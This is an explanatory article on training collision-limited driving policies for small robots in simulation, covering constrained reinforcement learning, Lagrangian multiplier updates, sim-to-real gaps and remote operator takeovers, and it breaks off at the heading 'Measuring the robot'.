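# Moving safe driving policies from simulation to small mobile robots with remote human steering

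## The robot, the simulator, the driving policy and the remote operator

Small wheeled robots deliver food along city sidewalks, and smaller ones race around indoor tracks at universities. Many of them steer by a *policy*, a learned program that turns sensor readings into steering and speed commands. Engineers can train a policy in a simulator, so that early crashes don't break a robot or hurt somebody, and then move it to a physical robot. The move rarely goes perfectly, so a person, the *operator*, watches the robot, usually from a distance, and can steer or stop it. Recordings of the operator's interventions then serve as new training data. A difficulty throughout this work is that a policy that keeps its collisions under a set limit in the simulator may exceed that limit on the robot.

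### Two kinds of robot

The F1Tenth car, recently renamed RoboRacer, is a one-tenth-scale model racing car, roughly half a metre long. Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Racing*, describe the usual build as a four-wheel-drive hobby chassis with a camera, a motion sensor, a small Nvidia Jetson computer, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The lidar scans a single plane. *Optimizing Real-Time Performances for Timed-Loop Racing under F1TENTH* (2022) gives its range as 10 m and its sweep as 270° in steps of 0.25°, repeated 40 times a second, so each sweep yields about 1,080 distances. The car steers with its front wheels, so it cannot turn on the spot. Its chassis can reach 40 mph (64 km/h), according to *F1/10* (2019). Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024), in *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*, put the price at about $3,800 and the running time at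 under an hour.

Sidewalk delivery robots are bigger, heavier and slower. The four-wheeled model on Avride's *delivery robot* page is 915 mm long, 659 mm wide and 851 mm high, carries up to 25 kg and drives at up to 8 km/h. It has a lidar that detects objects up to 60 m away, cameras for traffic lights, and ultrasonic sensors for objects that suddenly appear in front of it. Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company whose robots appear in much of the research, runs a similar machine that weighs 100 pounds (45 kg) and keeps to 5 mph (8 km/h) on sidewalks, as Government Technology reported in *Jersey City, N.J., Has a New Delivery Robot Named Coco*. The newer Coco 2 can reach 13 mph (21 km/h) on streets and in bike lanes, according to *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). Its onboard computer is a Jetson Orin NX (Coco Robotics, 2026).

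Research robots often use less hardware. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowPilot, a sidewalk policy that needs only one colour camera and a GPS receiver. The policy ran on a separate computer, which received the pictures over a network and sent back 10 to 20 commands a second.

### One driving step

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes tests of a Coco delivery robot in a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide. At each step, the robot takes an *observation*, which consists of the colour and depth images from the past second, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The policy turns the observation into an *action*, which is two numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed. The robot moves at those speeds until the next observation, a fifth of a second later. In *reinforcement learning*, a program also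 computes a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, such as the metres gained along the corridor. The training program repeats this step many times and adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward.

The same action can have different results, since a wheel can slip or a person can walk in. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) therefore describes the surroundings by the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.

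An *episode* is a run of steps from a start to an end, where the end may be the far side of the corridor, a collision or a time limit. Within an episode the next reward is not all that matters, so the training program adds up the later ones too, at a discount. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the total, or *return*, is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At five steps a second, a reward ten seconds away is 50 steps ahead. A discount factor γ of 0.99 keeps about 60% of that reward's value, while a γ of 0.9 keeps about 0.5%. The choice of γ therefore determines whether an obstacle at the other end of the corridor affects what the robot does now.

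The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s and earns a reward of 0.2 per step for 0.2 m of progress, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A box stands 0.6 m ahead, and one more step straight on makes a collision certain. Going straight earns three more steps of reward before the episode ends, which gives a Q-value of about 0.6. Swerving left halves the progress for three steps but then opens up 10 m of free corridor, which gives a Q-value of about 8.0, so a policy that favours high Q-values swerves.

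If only 1 m of corridor remains behind the box, the Q-value of swerving drops to about 1.25, and a crash forfeits only 0.65. A reward for progress therefore gives the policy little reason to avoid a collision near the finish. This is one argument for counting collisions separately, as a *safety cost*, and capping the expected cost per episode with a *safety limit*.

### Copying a human driver

*Behaviour cloning* trains a driving policy without a reward. A person drives while a computer records each observation and the command the person gave. Supervised learning (fitting a program to examples with known answers) then adjusts the policy until its commands match the recorded ones. The method is simple and the match can be very close, but problems start when the policy itself drives.

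A robot 0.66 m wide starts in the middle of the corridor, with 0.92 m free on either side, and drives at 1 m/s. The copied policy turns it half a degree per second too far to the left, an error that would hardly show in a comparison with the recordings. The robot is 11 cm off centre after 5 m and 44 cm off after 10 m, and it touches the wall after about 14.5 m. A human driver would have corrected long before. But the policy learned from recordings of a driver who stayed in the middle, so they contain no views from 44 cm off centre, and the policy's error there may be far larger than half a degree per second. The larger error leads to a still less familiar view, a process researchers call compounding.

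Recording more good driving may not teach a policy to recover from mistakes. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that about 50 hours of Coco driving rarely showed such recoveries. They created examples by shifting the recorded path sideways, recomputing what the camera would have seen from there, and supplying the way back as the correct answer. This cut the policy's position error one second ahead from 0.91 m to 0.65 m on off-course images, but only from about 0.36 m to 0.34 m on ordinary driving. The off-course test images were also synthetic, which probably makes the method look better than it is. In the tests on a 400 m route, an operator still stepped in four times.

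Peng and colleagues' behaviour-cloned policy reached the end of an empty, straight corridor in only 5 of 20 trials. It got stuck facing the wall and made unnecessary emergency stops. The policy had learned from about 2,000 steps, less than seven minutes of driving, so the result doesn't show how well behaviour cloning works with plenty of data. Still, the failures are the kind that compounding errors would produce. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the policy, which took raw images as input, learned to rely on irrelevant pixel values that change with the lighting.

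### Why training starts in simulation

A policy that learns by trial and error can crash the robot while it learns. In a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot would move and what its sensors would measure, a crash only requires a reset. On a physical F1Tenth racing car, broken parts often mean weeks out of service, according to *NeoRacer* (2026). *MIND-Stack* (2025) runs F1Tenth Gym, a simulator for this car, in steps of a hundredth of a second.

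Training time matters at least as much. Peng and colleagues trained an expert driver for a simulated road test by reinforcement learning over 20 million steps. Their delivery robot runs at five steps a second, so a physical robot would need 46 days of non-stop driving at that rate to gather as many, while a simulator can run as fast as its computer allows. The resulting expert still crashed in about 10% of episodes. Two standard reinforcement learning methods had learned hardly anything useful after 40,000 steps, equivalent to a little over two hours of driving at the robot's rate.

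The company Coco Robotics also trains its software in simulated streets before a robot leaves the warehouse, but its announcement gives no collision figures for the trained software.

The drawback of training in a simulator is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between the policy's behaviour in the simulator and on the physical robot. Charles and colleagues list sensor noise and the grip between tyre and road among the things simulators capture poorly. In the corridor, a policy may have learned to swerve at the last possible moment, 0.6 m from a box. If the real motors respond a fifth of a second later than the simulated ones, the robot travels another 20 cm before swerving and hits the box. A collision count from a simulator is therefore only a prediction for the robot, and a policy that meets a safety limit in simulation may not meet it on the robot.

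A robot can learn to drive without simulation. Peng and colleagues trained their delivery robot from scratch in a real corridor within 15 minutes, while a person corrected it with a joystick. It then avoided static obstacles in 85% of trials and walking people in 90%. The result is striking but comes from one short corridor. The researchers leave long routes to a set destination for later work, and millions of easily collected simulated steps look most useful for tasks of that size.

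### Three meanings of "safe"

People call such robots safe for different reasons, and one can hold without the others. A researcher may mean that the robot *crashes rarely during training*, which matters a great deal when it trains among people and walls but hardly at all in a simulator. Or the researcher may mean that the finished policy *crashes rarely after training*, when it drives by itself. A company may mean that *a person can stop the robot*, which can be true however well or badly the policy drives.

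The simulated expert of Peng and colleagues harmed nobody during training but crashed in one episode out of ten afterwards. A policy trained on a physical robot could also finish training without a collision, then drive into a wall on its first run alone if the operator had been keeping it off the walls. He and colleagues treat collision rates as less informative in their FlowPilot street tests because the operator took over when the robot came too close to something. They therefore report how much of the distance the operator drove.

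Being "able to stop the robot" can also mean very different arrangements. In the FlowPilot trials, researchers monitored every run and could take control at once with a joystick. Avride says its robots don't need constant monitoring; a robot that gets stuck signals a remote team, which can then take control. The remote team can free a robot from a snowbank but may be unable to prevent a collision that is half a second away. In Chicago, people who monitor the delivery robots can step in when problems arise, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Even so, a Serve Robotics robot and a Coco robot each shattered a bus shelter there within one week, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

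### One robot, from simulator to retraining

This example returns to the corridor, with an invented robot and invented numbers. Engineers build a simulated copy of the corridor with walls 2.5 m apart, some boxes and a few walking figures. They train the policy there for several million steps under a safety limit, until the simulated robot nearly always reaches the far end and seldom hits anything. They also vary the simulated friction, delays and lighting from episode to episode, a technique called *domain randomisation*, in the hope that the physical robot falls within the range.

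Next, the engineers build the remote link, which sends the robot's camera picture to the operator's laptop and joystick commands back to the robot. The *end-to-end delay* is the time between an event in front of the camera and the robot's response to the operator's command. If this delay is half a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre before it responds, which is more than half of the free space beside it. So the engineers cap the speed for the first drives. They also program a *safe stop*, which halts the robot automatically if the link fails, and a *safety filter*, a separate program that checks each command and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe.

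On the first morning, the policy runs on the robot unchanged from the simulator, which is called *zero-shot transfer*. The robot drives well for ten metres. Then low sunlight on the floor causes gaps in the depth images, and the robot veers towards the right-hand wall. The filter doesn't block the command because it relies on the same images. The operator takes control, slows the robot to 0.3 m/s, steers it left for three seconds and hands control back.

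That stretch is a *takeover*, and at five steps a second it covers 15 decisions. For each decision, the computer stores the observation, the *policy action* (straight on, at the capped speed) and the *human action* (slowly, to the left). These records show what the robot sees when it is off course and how the operator steers it back. Recordings of smooth human driving lack such examples.

After some days of such driving, the engineers retrain the policy on the takeovers. He and colleagues tested this step with FlowPilot, a policy first trained on about 300 hours of human driving instead of by reinforcement learning in a simulator. On routes totalling about 2.8 km, retraining on takeovers cut the share of distance under human control from 2.0% to 1.2%. If both versions drove every route, the difference is about 22 metres, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence. In the corridor,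 the engineers send the retrained robot out again and count takeovers per kilometre. If the takeovers still cluster where the sun comes in, the engineers can collect more of them there, or go back and add the sunlight to the simulator.

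## Training a driving policy in simulation under a safety limit

The simplest way to discourage crashes in training is to subtract a penalty from the reward after each crash, but it's hard to know how large the penalty should be.

### A penalty for crashes, or a limit on them

Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor can drive fast, drive carefully or stand still (the numbers here are invented). Fast driving earns a reward of 10 per episode and crashes in 30% of episodes. Careful driving earns 8 and crashes in 5%. Standing still earns no reward and causes no crashes. With a penalty p for each crash, the average scores are 10 − 0.3p, 8 − 0.05p and 0. Fast driving scores best if p is below 8, so a penalty of 5 produces a robot that drives fast and crashes often. Standing still scores best if p is above 160, so a penalty of 200 produces a robot that doesn't move.

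Any penalty between 8 and 160 works here, but the engineer doesn't know that range in advance, and it changes with the surroundings. If people crowd the corridor and the crash rates rise to 60% for fast driving and 20% for careful driving, standing still scores best at penalties of 40 or more. A penalty of 50, which worked in the quiet corridor, would now make the robot stand still. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this trade-off in CARLA, a simulator for full-size cars, and describe it in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Raising the weight on progress from 0.3 to 0.5 increased route completion by 2.1%, but it also increased collisions by 0.002 per km, from a base of roughly 0.006.

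A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the engineer name an acceptable crash rate instead of a price per crash. It keeps the states, actions, probabilities and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a safety cost for each step and a safety limit d. In the usual form, which Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, also use, training looks for the policy π that

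maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected return and J_c is the expected total safety cost of an episode. With d = 0.1 crashes per episode, careful driving passes and fast driving fails, however much reward it earns. Standing still passes too, but it earns nothing, so careful driving is the better choice of the two.

The textbook version discounts later costs as it does later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a crash, so a limit of 0.1 would permit about 0.27 crashes per episode at that step. An engineer who wants to limit crashes per episode should add them up without a discount.

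### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the problem is the *Lagrangian method*, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025). It returns to a penalty per crash but leaves the size of the penalty to the training program. The penalty is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and the policy tries to maximise

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

In practice, the program repeats a short loop:

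1. It runs the current policy for a batch of simulated episodes and averages their safety cost, J_c.
2. It replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.
3. It adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward minus λ times the cost.

If the limit d is 0.1 crashes per episode, the measured cost is 0.3 and the step size η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1, say from 2.0 to 2.1. Each simulated crash then takes 2.1 off the reward. If the measured cost were 0.05, λ would fall by 0.025 instead. The max(0, …) keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for crashing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is well within it.

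Working code may not follow this formula exactly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) updates λ with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step. Two of its runs began with costs 45 and 150 above the limit, yet the first update raised λ from 0.001 to 0.036 in both.

### Why λ swings

If the corridor robot starts training with λ at zero, crashes carry no penalty, so it drives fast and λ rises by 0.1 per update. After about 80 updates, λ passes 8 and careful driving scores better. The crash rate then drops to 0.05 and λ falls by 0.025 per update. After about four updates, λ is below 8 again and the robot goes back to driving fast. From then on, training alternates between one round of fast driving and four rounds of careful driving. The average crash rate over those five rounds is (0.3 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.1, exactly the limit, but no single round has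 that rate. If training stops on a fast round, the final policy has a crash rate of 0.3.

Real policies change in small steps, so their swings are smoother than this. But Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suspect that the oscillations in published training curves come from the same loop, in which λ falls once the policy is safe, training then favours reward, and the policy drifts back across the limit. Their remedy is applied only during training. When the program predicts that an action is over the limit, it samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost and shifts the policy towards it. They report fewer violations and smaller swings on simulated benchmark tasks.

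In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace the problem to the update rule. The rule makes λ a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. They add a term for the present excess and another for how quickly the cost is changing, which makes the rule a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller.

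The controller also needs tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated safety tasks, λ oscillates if the proportional term is too large and adjusts slowly if it is too small. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running total can also rise sharply when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. This may leave the policy overly cautious long after it has stopped crashing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still found oscillations with PID. Its replacement controller, which borrows a technique for cancelling disturbances, cut violations by 74% in the best case. The choice of controller looks far from settled.

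### The MetaDrive safety environment

Much of the evidence on driving comes from MetaDrive, a simulator that joins straights, curves, roundabouts and intersections into new road maps and fills them with traffic. The safety version also scatters cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road. The policy receives 240 lidar-like distance readings with a range of 50 m, the car's speed and steering, and the direction of the next checkpoints. It outputs steering, acceleration and braking.

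The reward in *MetaDrive* (2021) consists mainly of metres gained along the lane, with a small bonus for speed. The safety cost rises by 1 for each time step the car is in contact with another vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination, the *crash rate* is the share in which it hits another vehicle, and the *off-road rate* is the share in which it leaves the road. In the safety version, a collision doesn't end the episode, so a car can crash and still count as a success, and the success rate means little without the safety cost.

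For a sidewalk robot, MetaDrive is more useful for testing training methods than for testing driving, because its cars reach 80 km/h and its generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists. In MetaDrive, policies trained on only a few maps had a low safety cost on those maps but a high one on new maps, both with a fixed penalty and with the Lagrangian method.

### Choosing the safety cost

Even within MetaDrive, papers define the safety cost differently, so a cost of 2 per episode in one paper can't be compared with a cost of 2 in another. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) counts collisions with objects. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also counts leaving the road, and the tasks in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) add speeding.

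The simplest way to measure safety for a small robot is to count contacts. Contact is unambiguous, but it is rare under a decent policy, and counting it gives no warning before a collision. If a policy hits a person once in 1,000 episodes and the program runs 20 episodes per update, about 98% of updates contain no example of what to avoid.

Near misses happen more often than collisions. *MetaUrban* (2024), a simulator for sidewalk robots, penalises a robot that comes within 0.2 m of a pedestrian or another moving agent. Uddin and colleagues found that a reward with continuous feedback on closeness, lane position and smoothness led to 0.006 collisions per km, against 0.009 when the reward counted only events such as crashes. They put this feedback in the reward rather than in a separate cost, so their result is indirect evidence for near-miss costs. However, a large margin may make a robot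 wait where space is tight. A robot 0.66 m wide that must keep 0.5 m clear on each side needs 1.66 m of free sidewalk.

Leaving the path is a natural cost for a model racing car because the program can measure the car's distance from a planned line at every step. It matters for a delivery robot too, because the edge of its path may be a kerb.

The engineer must then decide how to weigh a scrape against hitting a person. If every time step of contact adds 1 to the cost, a robot that leans against a wall for three seconds at five steps a second accumulates a cost of 15, while one that knocks over a child and drives on may accumulate only 1. Assigning 1 to a scrape and 100 to hitting a person corrects the order, but a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per episode still makes hitting one person in 1,000 episodes as acceptable as one scrape in ten.

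Separate limits prevent this exchange. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. If the limit for hitting people is zero, λ can only rise or stay where it is under the standard update, because the measured cost can't fall below zero. Enough simulated accidents will then eventually make standing still the best policy. A very small positive limit avoids this, though measuring a cost that small takes many episodes.

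### Limiting the average or the worst cases

A policy can meet the limit on average even if a few episodes are very bad. Suppose 95 of 100 episodes have no cost and five have a cost of 2 each. The average is 0.1, so the policy meets the limit and λ does not change.

Keswani and colleagues instead limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. For the worst 10% in this example, it is (5 × 2 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 1. With the same limit of 0.1 and step size of 0.5, λ now rises by 0.45. A limit of d on the average cost of all episodes guarantees only that the worst fraction ε averages no more than d/ε. For d = 0.1 and the worst 5%, that permits an average cost of 2, which is the average for the worst 5% in this example.

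The program by Keswani and colleagues also learns to predict the whole spread of future costs, so that the policy can avoid actions with a small chance of a very high cost. It had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and they report that it had lower cost and higher return in MetaDrive traffic than the methods they compared it with. The weakness is that there is little data on the worst cases, since an estimate for the worst 5% of 100 episodes uses only five episodes. The worst cases also exclude any kind of accident that never happens in the simulator.

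A limit can also apply to each situation separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the single limit for pooling the risk of all situations, so that low risk in many easy corridors can offset high risk at one dangerous doorway. A second network can supply a different λ for each situation, but this tends to amplify the oscillations.

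### Constrained policy optimisation

At each update, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted safety cost at or below d and stay close to the old policy. The new policy must stay close because the predictions are reliable only near the old one. The Lagrangian method, by contrast, increases the penalty only after the policy has exceeded the limit. CPO needs more computation, and it can still exceed the limit because its predictions are approximate.

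Ahn (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, used CPO to train a simulated one-tenth-scale car to circle at a radius of 1 m as fast as possible while staying within 5 cm of the line. The simulated car learned to drift around the circle, but the physical car couldn't reproduce the drift. A similar method with a fixed penalty stopped learning as the tolerance got tighter. Ahn suspects that the penalty overwhelmed every useful signal at the start. On easier tasks, such as following a line at a set speed, the two methods did about equally well.

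*MetaDrive* compares CPO, fixed penalties and the Lagrangian method after 500,000 training steps, with a safety limit of 1 per episode. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods. SAC learns from fewer steps because it reuses old experience.

| Method | Safety cost per test episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 3.38 | 80% |
| SAC, Lagrangian with PID | 1.90 | 71% |
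| PPO, fixed penalty | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 1% |

The Lagrangian versions roughly halved the cost, and the PPO version also more than doubled the success rate. CPO's cost was slightly lower, but its success rate was erratic, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points over five runs. For a first attempt, a Lagrangian version of a familiar method seems the better choice. But every method that learned by trial and error exceeded the limit in the test.

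Josifovski and colleagues trained a robot arm with a simpler method that doesn't need λ. Their program improves only safety when the cost is well above the limit and only reward when it is well below. In a narrow band between these, it combines the two and removes the parts that conflict. However, results from a robot arm reaching for targets are weak evidence about driving among people.

### Recent results on driving tasks

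Newer experiments show the same pattern of fewer collisions and missed limits. Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, trained a Duckiebot, a small robot that follows lanes by camera, with a limit of 5 cm on its average distance from the lane centre and another of 0.02 collisions per episode. Each limit had its own λ. With continuous steering, collisions in simulation fell from 0.34 per episode under a fixed reward to 0.05, and the average deviation fell from about 10 cm to 3 cm. With a fixed set of commands, collisions fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The robots also drove farther on average, so they didn't buy safety by stopping. Still, the collision rates were 2.5 and 8.5 times the limit, and the results come from only two training runs per method. (The λ update printed in the paper subtracts the excess where it should add it, so anyone copying the formula should flip the sign.)

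Tetteh and Fleming ran a larger test in MetaDrive, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and a million training steps. They trained the Lagrangian version of PPO three times on small maps with light traffic and ten times on large maps with dense traffic, then tested each policy for 50 episodes. The policies exceeded the limit in 18.0% of episodes on the small maps and 39.2% on the large ones. In roughly four in five of the episodes that exceeded it, the cost was more than four times the limit. The test scenes came from the same pool as the training scenes, which should have made them easier.

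They also tested several methods on a simulated race track with walls and 200 barriers. The PID version had an average cost of 23.2, just under the limit of 25, but 15.3% of its episodes broke the limit, 8.7% had a cost above 100, and only one of its three training runs averaged below 25. Plain PPO averaged 291 and CPO 50. The ordinary Lagrangian method averaged 109 in one configuration and 11 in another. The two configurations differed in the starting value of λ, the number of learning passes over each batch and the random seeds. Because two versions of one method differed this much, small differences between methods are hard to trust.

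For delivery robots, the most relevant comparison is probably in *MetaUrban*, which uses a simulated Coco robot. On streets with only static obstacles, the Lagrangian method cut the average cost from 0.51 to 0.41, while the success rate fell from 66% to 60%. Among moving pedestrians, it halved both the cost, from 0.66 to 0.33, and the success rate, from 34% to 17%. In a separate set of unfamiliar scenes with pedestrians, the success rate fell from 24% to 8%, while the cost hardly changed (0.51 to 0.50). *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) presents a newer benchmark with the Coco robot, but it trains the robot with ordinary PPO, so it doesn't update this comparison.

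### Low cost from driving less

A policy can meet almost any safety limit by hardly moving. In the MetaDrive comparison, behaviour cloning had the lowest cost, 1.00, which was exactly the limit, but it reached the destination in only 1% of episodes. On Tetteh and Fleming's race track, none of the six methods they checked for progress completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 episodes. The methods with the highest costs were mostly those that travelled farthest.

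The effect is harder to spot when only some episodes stall. Tetteh and Fleming also tried adding a reward from a program that compares pictures of the scene with descriptions of safe driving. On the large MetaDrive maps, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so part of the improvement may have come from cars that barely drove. On the small maps, the same reward raised the share of episodes above four times the limit from 14.0% to 32.7%.

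Engineers can catch this by reporting distance or completed trips beside the safety cost. They can also add lack of progress to the constrained problem as a second cost, for instance by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode in which the corridor robot advances less than 5 m and limiting the average to 0.05. A robot that stands still then breaks this limit. If training can't satisfy both limits, both multipliers keep rising, and the engineer can see that the task, the robot's speed or one of the limits has to change.

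## Preparing the policy for a physical robot

A physical robot will respond to some commands differently from the simulated robot on which the policy met its safety limit. Engineers can measure some of these differences and correct the simulator. For the rest, they usually vary the simulator during training, or change the policy's inputs so that the differences matter less.

### Where the simulator and the robot differ

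Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the sim-to-real gap to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, wrong values for the effects it includes, and errors from calculating motion in small time steps. Training can make the gap worse, because a policy may come to rely on a simulator's mistakes. On small wheeled robots, the usual causes are these:

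| Cause | How it shows in the driving |
|---|---|
| Tyre slip | The car takes corners wider than in simulation, or spins |
| Motor cogging (magnets in the motor hold it at certain angles) | The robot starts with a jerk, or a low speed command doesn't move it at all |
| Steering bias (the wheels point slightly sideways at a command of zero) | The robot drifts to one side on straights |
| Battery sag (the voltage falls as the battery drains or the motor works hard) | The same throttle command gives a lower speed late in a run |
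| Actuation delay | Swerves start late, and the robot weaves because each correction arrives after the moment for it |
| Camera exposure | Sunlight or a bright window washes out a lane marking, and the robot loses the lane |
| Noisy position estimates | The steering twitches, or the robot follows a path beside the intended one |
| People who don't move as simulated | The robot waits for somebody who is waiting for it, or drives at somebody who doesn't step aside |

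Small errors in modelling friction or steering can take a robot off course. The tightest circle a car can drive without sliding has a radius of v²/(μg), where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity. At 1.6 m/s, this is 0.65 m if μ is 0.4 and 1.3 m if μ is 0.2. A policy that learned to corner on the grippier floor will therefore turn too wide on the slipperier one. In *Wheeled Lab*, Han, Shah and colleagues (2025) saw wider turns and quick spins on slippery surfaces. The effect of a steering bias grows with distance. If a model car has 33 cm between its axles and its wheels point 1° to the left, it ends up about 66 cm off a straight line after 5 m unless the policy corrects it.

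Lighting can affect a policy's performance as much as grip does. In *DeepRacer*, Balaji, Mallya and colleagues (2019) tested an early 1:18-scale car that steered using a single camera. One of their policies succeeded in three of six trials at 1 m/s under ordinary light and in none of six in bright sunlight. They also found it hard to keep the car at a constant speed as the battery level changed.

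### Why a limit met in simulation may not hold

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits the difference between the expected safety cost on the robot and in the simulator. It assumes that, for every situation and action, the robot's and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ by at most ε in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If ε is 0.01 and the simulator gives a 3% chance of touching the wall in the next step, the robot's chance is between 2% and 4%.

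Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost on the robot starting from situation s, and W(s) the same cost in the simulator. Each step costs between 0 and c_max.

1. The total can't exceed c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1 − γ).
2. The present step costs the same on both, so V(s) and W(s) differ only in what follows. Hence V(s) − W(s) = γ(E_robot[V] − E_sim[W]), where E_robot and E_sim average over the next situation on the robot and in the simulator.
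3. Adding and subtracting E_sim[V] splits this into γ(E_robot[V] − E_sim[V]) + γE_sim[V − W].
4. In the first part, the robot and the simulator place at most ε of their probability on different situations, and V varies by at most c_max/(1 − γ). This part is therefore at most γ·ε·c_max/(1 − γ).
5. If D is the largest difference between V and W in any situation, the second part is at most γD. So D ≤ γ·ε·c_max/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γ·ε·c_max/(1 − γ)².

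With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, while the highest possible cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is therefore almost useless for predicting the robot's cost, even when the simulator is wrong by only one percentage point per step.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that derivations of this kind overestimate how errors compound, and it provides a bound that can't be improved. But in the worst case, the real and simulated costs can still differ greatly. Suppose the real robot has a 1% chance per step of wedging itself against a wall and staying there permanently, and the simulated robot never does this. The simulated cost is then 0, and the real one is the sum of 0.99ᵗ(1 − 0.99ᵗ) over all steps t, or about 50. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, ε would have to be about 0.00001, or one step in 100,000. At five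 steps a second, that is one step in five and a half hours of driving, and nobody can measure a robot that precisely in every situation.

In the worst case, every error pushes the robot towards a crash and the robot never recovers. Real errors often push in different directions, and a policy that detects the robot is off course can steer it back. The bound therefore shows that a small error in the simulator doesn't guarantee safety on the robot, but it doesn't imply that the policy will fail there.

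Total variation also ignores the size of an error. If the simulator predicts an exact position and the robot ends up a millimetre away, the total variation is 1, the same as if the robot had ended up in another room. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the predicted and actual positions are. In its bound, the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance, where L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. If L is 0.5 per metre and the robot ends each step 1 mm from the prediction, the extra cost is at most about 0.05. At 1 cm it is at most about 0.5, five times a limit of 0.1. Both L and the distance are unknown until the robot has driven.

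### A racing comparison

An older experiment illustrates how much can change in practice. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues trained four policies to steer an F1Tenth car at a constant 1 m/s using nine lidar distances. Two learned by reinforcement learning, one with SAC and one with the older DDPG, and were rewarded for progress around the track, with no safety cost. The other two learned to copy a program that followed the middle of the track, one from recordings on a single track and one from three. On the simulated training track, none of the four hit anything in 30 runs.

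Each policy then drove ten runs of up to a minute on a physical track 13 m long. The SAC policy went farthest, 61.8 m on average, but it bumped along the side of the track 4.7 times per run. The policy that had copied driving on a single track covered 53.9 m and had no collisions. The other two crashed before the end of the first turn in all ten runs. One of them had copied driving on three tracks and had driven all three in simulation without a collision.

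If each bump adds 1 to the safety cost, the SAC policy's cost rose from 0 in simulation to 47 times a limit of 0.1 on the physical car. The physical track also had a different shape, so part of the increase may come from the track and not the car. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the bumps to the reward, which favoured cutting corners and left little room for error. The reinforcement learning policy drove 15% farther than the best copy but less safely, though training with a cost for touching the wall might have changed the result.

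### Measuring the robot

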